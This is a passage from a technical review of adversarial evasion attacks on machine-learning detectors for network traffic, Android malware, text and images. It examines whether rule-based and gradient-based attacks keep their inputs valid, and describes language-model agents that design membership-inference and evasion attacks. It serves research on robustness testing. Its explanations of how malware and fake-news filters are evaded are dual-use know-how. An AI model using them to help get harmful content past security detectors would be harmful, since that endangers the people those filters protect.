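Rule-based attacks have limited reach partly because they are hard to move between fields. They also miss valid changes within the field they were written for, because they can only try changes that their author thought of and was confident were valid.

Even a correct rule can prevent an attack from finding some evasions. One of FENCE's functions changes a total, holds the count constant and recomputes the average so that the three stay consistent. In the earlier traffic example, this function would never break the constraint, but it couldn't produce the evasion that regroups the same bytes into four connections, because it never changes the number of connections. A rule writer who had thought of regrouping the bytes could have added a function for it in a few lines.

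The published attacks have many such gaps. The botnet attack treats received traffic as fixed, although Chernikova and Oprea assume that the attacker controls the computer at the other end and could make it reply. It also keeps values inside ranges seen in the training data, which excludes traffic that is possible but unusual. In the website test, Chernikova and Oprea let the attack change only 31 of the 89 features because others, such as those based on URL parameters, are harder to change. The owner of a malicious site could presumably still rename its parameters if doing so were profitable.

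Li froze every feature that the sender can influence only indirectly, which is 91 of the 272 features across the five datasets, or about a third. Freezing features can also create invalid records. For example, one dataset contains both the number of bytes sent and the sending rate. The attack may change the bytes but not the rate, so the two can contradict each other. Li reports that the attack never violated its constraint, and rightly adds that this is true by construction, because the check only confirms that frozen features stayed frozen. The attack does not keep packet counts whole, keep related features consistent or ensure that the malicious traffic still works. Its permitted set is therefore neither sound nor complete, since it includes some invalid records and leaves out some valid ones.

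TextFooler replaces one word with one word, so it can't reorder a sentence, merge two sentences or turn "a boring film" into "I wanted my two hours back". A person writing a review could make all of these changes.

The search further narrows which features an attack changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that FENCE never changed most features and made large changes to only two, mainly the number of bytes sent on port 443. The rules allowed other changes, but FENCE follows the largest gradient and stops at its first success. The malware attack also left a whole block of changeable features alone, in its case because none of its edits imports a library.

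These omissions matter mainly when an attack fails. TextFooler did worst on fake-news detection, where the three models still classified 16% to 19% of articles correctly after the attack. Jin and colleagues found that the attack easily made real news look fake but had much more trouble making fake news look real. Someone trying to get past a fake-news filter needs to do the latter, but can rewrite the whole article. TextFooler's failures are therefore very weak evidence of how well the filter would hold up.

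Rule writers who allow more kinds of change can explore more possible attacks, but they risk admitting invalid ones, so each new kind of change needs its own reason to think it is valid. Jin and colleagues note that a longer list of neighbours or a lower similarity threshold would give more varied candidates, but the results would drift further from the original meaning.

### Attacks that AI agents design

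The discussion so far has assumed that a person does the work of moving an attack to a new dataset. If AI agents can do it, poor adaptability is a much weaker objection to rule-based attacks. It matters little that an attack fits only one dataset if an agent can write one for the next dataset in an afternoon.

The best evidence for this comes from a related problem, membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular text or image was in a model's training data. In *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)*, first released in March 2026, Tran, Kotevska and Xiong had language-model agents design such attacks. One agent proposes new ideas, another improves the best earlier ones, and others write the code, run it and analyse the results. All the agents draw on a shared database of past attempts. Tran and colleagues limited the search to 100 designs and two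 hours.

The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a random item from the training data gets a higher score than a random item from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. On scientific papers, the best human design had an AUC of 0.547 against a small language model, and the agents raised this to 0.730. The gains were smaller against models that show their reasoning, from 0.777 to 0.827 on papers and from 0.799 to 0.843 on books. The agents did almost as well when they started without the human design. They couldn't get about 15% to 20% of the designs to run, partly because the test environment had a fixed set of software libraries.

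These results probably understate what agents can do now. Most runs used Qwen-3-80B, an open-weight model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 found a stronger attack in the one setting where Tran and colleagues compared the two.

To move the system to a new setting, the user supplies code that loads the model and data, a description of the inputs, and an evaluation function that scores each design. Tran and colleagues used this method to move from text generators to models that describe images. They suggest that replacing the evaluation function would also let the agents look for attacks that work across fields, though they haven't tested health or finance. The attacks remained specialised. The best one for scientific papers transferred well to mathematics and biomedical texts but not to computer code. Hand-written attacks have the same limited reach, but replacing one of the system's attacks takes only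 two hours of machine time.

This is harder to apply to evasion because the evaluation function has more to check. In membership inference, the user already knows which items were in the training data, so the function only has to compare a design's guesses with a list. No input is altered, so none can become invalid. In an evasion attack, the function has to check both that the model was fooled and that the altered claim, program or sentence is still valid. To "replace the evaluation function" for medical claims, an expert would still have to write down what makes a claim possible and what the biller needs from it.

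A search can also exploit whatever its evaluation function fails to rule out, as Tran and colleagues' tests on images illustrate. The agents raised the AUC on two image collections to 0.752 and 0.770, but a simple classifier that used only the images, and not the model under attack, scored 0.796 and 0.944. The training images evidently looked different from the others, so an attack could score well without detecting anything the model had memorized. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect both memorization and this difference between the images.

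One of the agents' attacks on text is also hard to explain. It rates a text as more likely to be training data when the model fails to reproduce its rarer words, which is the opposite of what memorisation should produce. The attack may be detecting a real pattern or just a difference between the two sets of texts, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Tran and colleagues checked the best design from each search by hand before reporting its results, and people testing evasion attacks would have at least as much reason to do the same.

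*Claudini* (March 2026) reports that agents improved on published algorithms for attacking language models, mostly by recombining algorithms designed by humans. It also reports that the agents did much worse without a library of these algorithms.

*LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (Lan and Nait-Abdesselam, 2025) comes closer to the subject of validity, since it uses language models to evade malware detectors. In its attack, LAMLAD, one language model adds entries to the list of features that describes a malicious app, such as the permissions it requests. Another judges whether the list still looks malicious and explains why. The attack reached success rates of about 97% and needed roughly three attempts per app.

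But LAMLAD changed only feature lists. It passed the altered lists to the detector as rows of zeros and ones, and Lan and Nait-Abdesselam don't report rebuilding, installing or running any app. They assume the malware would still work because the attack never removes a feature. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it is untested. Adding the matching code and settings to a real app could break the app or introduce side-effect features. The 97% is therefore a raw success rate, and the valid success rate is unknown.

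LAMLAD gives some idea of how far documentation can replace an expert. When Lan and Nait-Abdesselam gave the language models passages from the official Android developer documentation, GPT-4o's accuracy at telling malicious apps from harmless ones rose from 81.5% to 97.5%. The agents seem able to use expert knowledge well when it is already written down. That helps less in the fields Dyrmishi and colleagues had in mind, where the documentation describes the features but often leaves out the constraints between them.

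Agents therefore greatly reduce the work of designing attacks and somewhat reduce the expert knowledge needed. They probably increase running time, since they search many designs before finding the first useful attack, and LAMLAD also queries language models for every app. None of these studies shows agents supplying a trustworthy validity test. Tran and colleagues took the correct answers from known labels, and Lan and Nait-Abdesselam assumed validity.

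Agents could write a validity test for medical claims, and a current model would probably produce a sensible first draft from the coding manuals. Someone would then have to check that the test accepts real claims, including rare ones, and rejects claims a clinical coder knows are impossible. Some fields already have a fairly reliable test, such as running an altered program in a virtual machine to see whether it still works. In those fields, making attacks easier to design should extend their reach almost at once. Where the only test is an expert's opinion, agents can produce candidates much faster than the expert can check them.

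## Testing whether rule-based attacks preserve meaning

A hand-written attack rule is meant to allow only changes that preserve the input's meaning or function. Researchers can test this by running the altered software or by asking people what the altered text means. In both fields, many rules that seemed sound to the people who wrote them have failed the test.

### Four tests for altered software

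No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same, so researchers use partial tests. The table lists four, from easiest to hardest to pass.

| Test | A fault it catches | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The program builds | Code so malformed that the packaging tool rejects it | Code that the phone rejects later |
| It installs | A damaged package | A crash when the user opens the app |
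| It runs without crashing | A missing part that the app needs at startup | Spyware that opens normally but no longer steals anything |
| It behaves as before | A text message that the original sends and the altered version doesn't | Any change in behaviour that the test never triggers |

*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android malware detectors. In two cases, researchers checked only that the altered apps would build. In most of the others, they installed or opened some apps, often only a few, by hand. Scano and colleagues argue that none of the ten evaluations reliably tested whether the malware still did its damage. Malware often works in the background, so an app can still open and respond to taps after losing its malicious function.

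One test runs the original and the altered app on the same real phone, because some malware does nothing harmful when it detects a simulated phone. One tool taps through the app's screens in a fixed order, while another records calls to security-related Android functions, such as those for networking and storage. The altered app fails if it crashes, if it runs added code that should stay dormant, or if it never calls a function that the original called.

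This test is much stricter than opening the app, but it can still give the wrong result. It compares which functions the two versions call, so an altered app that sent stolen contacts to the wrong address could pass. Each pair of apps ran for only four minutes, so the test would miss any difference that appeared later. If a piece of malware waits for a command from a server that has shut down, neither version does anything and the two look identical. The test could also fail a working app, for instance if a slow connection stopped it from making a call that the original had made.

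### A retest of Android attacks

Scano and colleagues applied the test to their own attack, DroidBreaker, and to three earlier ones. One of the earlier attacks, by Pierazzi and colleagues, copies pieces of harmless apps into the malware behind a condition that is never true. The copied code never runs, so in theory the attack cannot change the malware's behaviour.

In a test against one detector, the attack's original software built only 4 of 100 altered apps, and none of the 4 ran. After Scano and colleagues repaired one fault, all 100 apps installed, but none of the 50 they tried ran, because Android rejected parts that a supporting tool had added along with the copied code. After a second repair, all 50 ran. Of these, 32 (64%) behaved as before according to the paper's table, or 38 (76%) according to its text. Scano and colleagues suggest that the others behaved differently because the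 added conditions run even though the code behind them doesn't.

ADE, published by other researchers in 2020, did worse. It couldn't produce any altered apps from the new malware collection, so Scano and colleagues tested apps its designers had released. AdvDroidZero, from 2023, is a black-box attack.

| Attack | Installed | Ran without crashing | Behaved as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original software | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
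| The same, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 (38 in the text) |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero (black-box) | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker (white-box) | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker (black-box) | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

A researcher who stopped at installation would have given ADE a perfect score, although only 16% of its apps kept their behaviour.

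Samples of 50 leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval is about 81% to 97% for DroidBreaker (46 out of 50) and about 42% to 69% for AdvDroidZero (28 out of 50). These intervals don't overlap, so DroidBreaker very probably preserves behaviour more often on this test.

Scano and colleagues designed both DroidBreaker and the test, and they repaired a rival's software, which weakens the comparison. They traced all four of DroidBreaker's white-box failures to their tools. Two apps broke even when unpacked and repacked without changes, and the recording tool missed parts of the other two. Similar faults may account for some of the rivals' failures. An older attack may also fail on newer software for reasons its designers could not have foreseen. Scano and colleagues have released their test code, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

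The test results also lower the attacks' success rates. AdvDroidZero got 84% of malicious apps past a research detector called Drebin. Scano and colleagues multiplied this by the attack's average rate of preserved behaviour, 28 out of 50, and reported a corrected success rate of 48% (the rounded figures give 47%). The same correction lowers DroidBreaker's rate on Drebin from 94% to 86%.

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if evading the detector and keeping the app working are independent. They may not be, because an app that needs more changes to evade detection is probably more likely to break. If 84 of 100 apps evade the detector and 56 of 100 still work, anywhere from 40 to 56 could do both. The average also combines apps from two malware collections and results from several detectors, so the rate for Drebin alone could differ.

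The corrected figure may be too high for another reason. Only 66 of 100 AdvDroidZero apps installed, but 42 of the 50 in the later tests ran, so those 50 probably came from the apps that had installed. If the 84% includes apps that can't be installed, the estimate falls to about 31%. Testing the apps that got past Drebin would avoid both problems.

### Asking people about altered text

The most direct way to test whether an altered text keeps its meaning is to ask readers. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) did this for two synonym attacks, TextFooler (described earlier) and one that uses a genetic algorithm. Ten people rated each altered text from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved its meaning. Morris and colleagues set the pass mark at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

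The wording of the question matters. Many earlier studies asked how similar the two texts were, but Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when they mean different things. In one example, TextFooler changed a review's description of a film from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". The classifier switched from negative to positive, which is a reasonable reading of the new text.

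Morris and colleagues then used people's ratings to set stricter rules for TextFooler. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole texts, and added a grammar checker. The average ratings rose to about 4. The attack's success rate on short film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%, and it fell by at least 71 percentage points on each of five datasets. The success rate depended heavily on the word-similarity threshold they had chosen. When they removed only that threshold, success on the film reviews rose to 52.9%.

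Stricter thresholds also exclude some valid changes, so the fall in successful attacks doesn't show that all the lost ones were invalid. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that people who swapped words by hand, seeing the classifier's response after each change, found a substantial number of evasions that kept the meaning. Some valid word-swap attacks like these probably fall outside the stricter thresholds.

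In a later, larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 adults about more than 3,000 reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine word-replacement attacks. Participants first saw each text by itself and said whether it was positive or negative, whether its grammar was correct, how clear it was and whether a computer had altered it. They also picked out any words that looked changed. Later they saw originals and altered versions together and rated from 1 to 4 how well the altered version kept the original's meaning.

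| Texts | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |

Readers gave about 28% of the altered texts the wrong label, but they also mislabelled about 11% of the originals, so the alterations account for roughly 17 percentage points. Readers labelled the texts altered by BAE and CLARE correctly little more often than chance. Both methods use a language model to suggest words that fit a gap in the sentence, so they can replace "good" with "bad" in "the film was good".

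Whether TextFooler preserves meaning depends on the standard used. Readers gave its altered texts the original label almost as often as they did unaltered reviews, but they rated the preservation of meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. That low rating matters more to someone spreading a particular false claim, who needs the altered text to still make that claim, than to someone trying to get a hostile review past a filter, who may only need the text to stay hostile.

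Researchers also disagree about whether an attack should count as valid if it would make a reader suspicious. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that phishing emails and fake news have to convince people, so a text that looks machine-altered is no real threat. Scano and colleagues argue that fooling a detector and fooling a person are separate goals, and they don't require altered apps to look genuine to an analyst. Each position suits its field, since phishing victims read the altered text but malware victims don't read the code.

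The 2023 study covered only English reviews of up to 50 words. It also balanced texts with few changes against texts with many, so its averages may differ from those an attack would produce in normal use.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which built a benchmark from 14 attack methods, reports an even lower figure. Only about 10% of the altered texts kept their original label according to at least four of five annotators. But the researchers included only the automatically generated texts that fooled three different models. This may have favoured texts whose meaning had changed, since good models would all change their predictions for such texts.

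### Why similarity scores are only a stand-in for meaning

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most text attacks, like TextFooler, accept an altered text if its similarity score is above a threshold. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) explains that embedding models place words close together if they appear in similar contexts, so "hot" and "cold" can have similarity scores as high as those of true synonyms. TextFooler uses word vectors adjusted to push opposites apart. This helps, but TextFooler still replaced "hardly" with "just".

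Whole sentences pose a further problem, because changing one word is often enough to reverse the meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a similarity check meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness. The check missed this reversal because it flagged only scores below 0.60, and the rewrite scored 0.96.

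The check accepted all 71 rewrites, including the 56 that changed the meaning. A better threshold would not have helped much, because the rewrites that changed the meaning scored between 0.832 and 0.9997 and the 15 faithful ones scored between 0.869 and 0.993. Even thresholds that Frias tuned on the test texts did only slightly better than guessing.

Some embeddings do contain useful information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine embedding set-ups ranked the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. But a fixed threshold does not distinguish a change in meaning from a change in wording. Frias also tried a rule that took shared words into account, with settings taken from one set of texts. On two other sets, it was 75% and 53% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

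These were small sets of texts and the work of one author, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere, but other researchers have seen the same effect. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to a long sentence about grant funding gives a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gives 0.98.

Synonym attacks change few words, so similarity scores tend to be high even when the new words change the meaning. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tested attacks on language models that review scientific papers, reports a similarity of about 0.99 for TextFooler and treats this as evidence that the attack preserved meaning. The human ratings of TextFooler give good reason to doubt that inference.

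The same similarity score can also mean different things in different tasks. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a synonym attack to fool BERT and then asked GPT-4o to label the altered texts. The average similarity between original and altered texts was 0.85 for both film reviews and news articles, but GPT-4o gave the original label to 87% of the news articles and only 66% of the film reviews. This is probably because a news article has many words that indicate its topic, while one or two words can decide whether a short review is positive.

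An attack makes the problem worse by searching for texts that pass the threshold and change the classifier's answer. Suppose 1,000 altered reviews pass the threshold, and 950 of them keep their meaning while 50 have reversed it. A good classifier might misjudge only 1% of the 950 and correctly change its answer for 90% of the 50. The attack counts every changed answer as a success, so it reports about 55 successes, but about 45 of these are reversed reviews that the classifier labelled correctly. More than four in five successes are therefore invalid, even though 95% of the texts that passed the threshold kept their meaning. If a better classifier misjudged only 0.1% of the 950, almost all the successes would be invalid.

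Some attacks also try to raise the similarity score directly. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (Moraffah and Liu, 2024) includes BERTScore in its attack's objective, then uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to measure how well the results keep their meaning. Using a second score is better than reporting the one the attack optimised. But both scores compare embeddings, so a sentence whose meaning has been reversed could still score highly on both.

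### Language models as judges

A language model can read both texts and answer a direct question about their meaning, so it may avoid some of these errors. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the judgements of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite with those of two people on 150 examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 between the model and one person, 0.64 between the model and the other, and 0.63 between the two people.

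The model therefore agreed with each person about as well as people agreed with each other. A kappa of 0.63 between two people also means they often disagreed about whether two texts were equivalent, so even a perfect judge could not agree with everyone.

In a study by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o gave the original label to between 61% and 66% of altered film reviews, depending on which of five attacks was used, and ten volunteers did so for between 63% and 70%. The volunteers saw texts from attacks with a larger query budget, so the comparison is only approximate. Both ranges are well below GPT-4o's 91.5% accuracy on the original reviews.

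A judge that is also a classifier can make the same mistakes as the model under attack. Guo and colleagues also attacked a version of GPT-4o and succeeded on 72% of the film reviews. If GPT-4o gives an altered review a new label, the meaning may have changed or the attack may have fooled GPT-4o too. The volunteers' similar results suggest that most of the changes in meaning were real. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite are far behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably make better judges.

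Some attacks use a language model to check similarity during the search, as *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) does. The search can then find texts that the model wrongly accepts as similar, just as it can find texts that wrongly pass a similarity threshold. The final test therefore needs a different judge, and preferably some human reviewers.

Newer attacks may preserve meaning better because they rewrite whole passages instead of swapping words. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) tests rewrites meant to fool detectors of AI-written text. Three people examined 300 pairs and judged at least 92% of the rewrites fluent and faithful to the topic. This result favors the attack, but staying on topic is an easier standard than keeping the meaning. Changing "do not administer the drug" to "administer the drug", for example, reverses the meaning but keeps the topic.

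### What "valid by construction" is worth

An attack is valid by construction only if its rule preserves meaning and the software applies the rule correctly, and either condition can fail. A well-known rule for disguising code turns a "for" loop into a "while" loop by moving the step that advances the counter to the end of the loop. This works for most loops, but if the loop contains a "continue" command, which skips to the next round, the new version also skips that step and may run forever.

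Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found that rules meant to change how code looks without changing what it does often fail. They applied 39 published rules of this kind to a new collection of code and checked up to 20 altered functions per rule by hand. They rejected 23 of the rules for changing what the code did. Some of these may have worked on the code they were designed for, but anyone who reuses an attack in a new setting runs the risk that its rules will no longer preserve meaning.

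Passing such a check is only moderate evidence that a rule is safe. If a rule makes no errors in 20 randomly chosen functions, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Designers' claims that an attack is valid by construction are most reliable when they concern arithmetic. If FENCE, the network attack described earlier, computes a total from its parts, the total will be consistent as long as the code is correct. Claims about preserving function or meaning are much less reliable. In the Android retest, attacks that were supposed to preserve behaviour did so for between 16% and 92% of the apps that Scano and colleagues ran, even after one of the attacks was repaired. A reader couldn't tell from the designers' claim alone where in that range an attack would fall.

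DroidBreaker ran 50 modified apps and found that 46 still worked, which shows that careful rules can preserve function most of the time. One checked success is enough to prove a vulnerability, but reporting a valid success rate requires testing a random sample of the successes. A sample of 50 gives a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points, and a sample of about 400 would reduce it to 5. Without this test, the published figure for a rule-based attack is a raw success rate, just as it is for general-purpose search.

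## General-purpose search without domain rules

The best-known general-purpose search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which comes from research on images. PGD limits how far the altered input can be from the original, and most alternatives use the same kind of limit.

### Projected gradient descent

The panda attack moved every pixel once, in the direction that raised the model's error. PGD takes many smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the update for an image x with correct label y:

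δₜ = proj( δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δₜ₋₁), y)) )

Here δₜ is the total change after t steps, f is the model, L measures its error, ∇L is the slope of that error with respect to the change, and α is the step size. No pixel may change by more than ε. If a step takes a pixel past that limit, "proj" (projection) cuts its change back to ε. The attack starts from a random change within the limit. For small photographs, ε is usually 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues took ten steps of 2/255 when they used PGD in training.

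The earlier traffic detector computes s = a/100 − c/20 from total bytes (a), connections (b) and bytes per connection (c), and raises an alarm when s is above 0. Suppose PGD may change each number by up to 60% of its original value, in steps of 20%, and skips the random start. Lowering a and raising c both lower the score. The first step takes (1000, 10, 100) to (800, 10, 120), which scores 2. The second gives (600, 10, 140), which scores −1 and raises no alarm. If the attack continued, its fourth step would lower a to 200, and projection would bring it back to 400.

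No traffic could produce (600, 10, 140), because ten connections of 140 bytes carry 1,400 bytes, not 600. PGD also never changes b, the number of connections, because the formula doesn't contain b and so its slope for b is zero. Yet on real traffic, b alone determines whether the alarm sounds.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) needs the model's gradient, so the attacker must have full access to the model or build a substitute and hope that attacks on it also work on the original. PGD also treats every combination of values within the perturbation limit as possible, which is rarely true of tabular data.

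### Search without gradients

An attacker who can only send queries can use score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence, or decision-based attacks, which use only its final answer. The systematic review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction.

A score-based attack can estimate the gradient by changing one feature slightly at a time. In the traffic example, the score is 5.1 when a rises to 1,010 and 4.9 when it falls to 990, so the slope is 0.2/20 = 0.01, which matches the formula. This takes two queries per feature, or 6,144 for a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, so practical versions usually test only some of the features at each step. Some queries may also be impossible to send. Ten connections of 100 bytes never carry 1,010 bytes, so an attacker who can only send real traffic couldn't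 send the first query.

A decision-based attack can start from a different input that the model already classifies the way the attacker wants and move it towards the original. Suppose the attacker has a harmless record, (600, 2, 300), which scores −9. The point halfway to the malicious record is (800, 6, 200), which scores −2 and still escapes detection. The point halfway from there to the malicious record is (900, 8, 150), which scores 1.5 and sets off the alarm, so the boundary lies between these two points. The attacker can keep halving the gap using only the detector's yes-or-no answers. Both starting records are real, but the points between them are not possible records. Six connections of 200 bytes carry 1,200 bytes, not 800, and eight of 150 also carry 1,200, not 900.

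Genetic search keeps a population of candidates and breeds the best ones. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, used it to find one noise pattern that makes models misjudge many different images. In each generation, the algorithm draws a few candidates at random and keeps the fittest as a parent. It then builds each child by taking every number from one parent or the other with equal chance, and replaces a few numbers with random ones. The fitness of a pattern Δ is

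fitness = Γ(Δ) − λ · max(0, ‖Δ‖ − ε)

where Γ measures how much misclassification the pattern causes, ‖Δ‖ is its size, and λ sets the penalty for exceeding the limit ε. After 64 generations, the pattern had cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 76.1% to 30.9%. Apart from a cap on how far each pixel can move, the size penalty is the only thing that keeps the images recognisable.

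Mixing two traffic records can produce an impossible record, whereas mixing two noise patterns just produces another noise pattern. Suppose the first value in each record is a total that must equal the product of the other two. The records (1000, 4, 250) and (1500, 10, 150) are both possible. A child with the first record's total and the second's other values is (1000, 10, 150), which is impossible because 10 × 150 is 1500.

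| Method | Needs from the model | Treats as possible |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Gradients | Any combination of values within the limit |
| Score-based search | Confidence scores, many queries | An input with one feature nudged |
| Decision-based search | Final answers, usually more queries | Any point between two real inputs |
| Genetic search | Scores or answers, many queries | Any mixture of two candidates |

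### A distance limit is a rule about meaning

Broadly defined, an adversarial example is any input designed to make a model's answer differ from the true one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this definition is hard to use because someone has to supply the true answer for every altered input. Researchers therefore require the altered input to stay within a distance ε of the original and assume that the true answer hasn't changed. TextFooler's similarity threshold serves the same purpose.

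*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines a change as adversarial only if the true label stays the same and the altered input is still in the model's domain, since the model isn't required to label inputs outside its domain. Standard PGD checks neither condition.

The common distances measure the largest change to any one number (L∞), the straight-line distance (L2) or how many numbers changed (L0). None of them takes account of what the picture shows. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, point out that penalising squared L2 distance implicitly defines similarity of meaning as a bell curve centred on the original image:

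p(x′) ∝ exp(−c‖x′ − x‖²)

Two changes to an image can have the same L2 size without being equally faithful to the original. Tramèr and colleagues show this with a photograph of a goldfinch. One change replaces the bird with a pineapple, while another of the same L2 size adds random noise that is almost invisible.

### Where the rule fails on images

An invariance-based adversarial example changes what a person sees while the model's answer stays the same, whereas the usual attack tries to change the model's answer without changing the true one. Tramèr and colleagues made such examples from handwritten digits. For each image, they found the closest image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations to line the two up, and copied over parts of the difference. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

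The researchers then asked 40 people to label the results, and counted an attack as successful when at least 70% agreed on a new digit. The attack succeeded on 55 of 100 images when it kept the number of changed pixels small, and on 37 when it could change every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered images by hand under the same 0.4 limit, and 88% of these succeeded.

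One model in the study came with a mathematical proof that it would classify at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It kept the original label for 96 of the 100 automatically altered images, which is consistent with the proof. But it agreed with the people on 63% of those images (60% in the paper's introduction) and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it assumes the original label is still right even when the altered image shows a different digit.

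Lowering the distance limit to exclude invalid changes can also exclude valid ones. Suppose one change to an image of the digit 3, at distance 2, makes it look like a 5, while another, at distance 3, leaves it looking like a 3. Any limit below 3 excludes the valid change, and any limit of 3 or more permits the invalid one, so no distance limit can make the permitted set for this image both sound and complete.

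A better distance measure could avoid this if it always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself. A tester who had one could label a new image correctly without the model, by comparing it with one known example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest.

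Bartoldson and colleagues found similar failures in colour photographs at the standard limit of 8/255. AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks, fooled their best model on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the altered images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this test, 727 of the images (28%) were invalid. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people made the same mistake, because the picture now seemed to show something else. The rest showed no clear object.

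Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. There were only three raters, all from one team, and some of the photographs were hard to recognise before the attack, but every rater did at least 21% worse on the altered versions than on the originals. The share of invalid images would probably be lower for a weaker model. Bartoldson and colleagues cite other research that found attacks on robust models fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

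Large changes can also leave the meaning intact. If a white digit on a black background moves two pixels to the left, many pixels along its edges switch between black and white, the largest change a pixel can make, but the digit is the same. Zhang and colleagues built attacks by scaling, shifting and distorting digits, and report more success against defended classifiers than with ordinary distance limits. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) observes that the classical attacks all cap the size of the change and succeed when the prediction changes. It studies large changes that leave the model's answer the same, which it says researchers have hardly examined.

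There is even less reason to expect a distance limit to preserve meaning in tables. Changing an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one feature, but Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that a lender would be right to reject the new application. *TabAttackBench*, by He, Ouyang and colleagues, uses a loan record to illustrate a "minor yet realistic" attack. The attack raises the loan's duration from 24 months to 31.3 and the amount from 2,384 marks to 4,606, and lowers the borrower's age from 64 to 58.6. The model's prediction changes from "no default" to "default", which may well be correct, since the borrower now wants almost twice as much money.

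Some researchers argue that attacks on tabular data needn't preserve the true label. According to the review, Kireev and colleagues consider a threat real whenever an attacker reaches their goal with a feasible input, even if the true label has changed. This is reasonable for a fraudster who cares only about the payout. But someone still has to specify the attacker's goal, which a distance limit doesn't do either.

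### Why the search breaks constraints

General-purpose search changes each feature without regard to the others. In the traffic example, PGD lowered the total bytes and raised the bytes per connection, although with ten connections the two can only rise or fall together. How often such changes break a rule depends on the type of rule. Almost any independent change breaks a rule that one number must equal the product of two others, but small changes usually satisfy a rule that a hostname can't be longer than its address.

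The more features an attack changes, the more rules it can break. He et al. ran PGD and four other general-purpose attacks on eleven tables and four types of model. On the eight tables with only numerical columns, PGD and two related methods typically changed 80% to 100% of the features.

Categories cause a different problem. Switching a record's network protocol from TCP to UDP means changing the TCP column from 1 to 0 and the UDP column from 0 to 1. In most of their comparisons, He et al. let each column change by at most 0.3, so PGD could never switch a record's protocol. It could only produce fractions, such as 0.7 for TCP and 0.3 for UDP.

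PGD changed about half of the category columns in the benchmark, while most of the other attacks changed almost none of them when the target was a neural network. PGD's random start seems a likelier cause than its projection step, which He et al. credit with an unusual ability to handle categories. Most category columns contain 0, and a random start pushes about half of them above 0 and half below. Clipping then returns the negative values to 0, which leaves about half the columns changed. This explanation fits the results on census records with 105 columns, where PGD changed 52% of the columns when attacking a simple neural network, and plain random noise also changed 52%. Without the random start, PGD changed 5% and had a slightly higher success rate, 29.9% against 29.1%.

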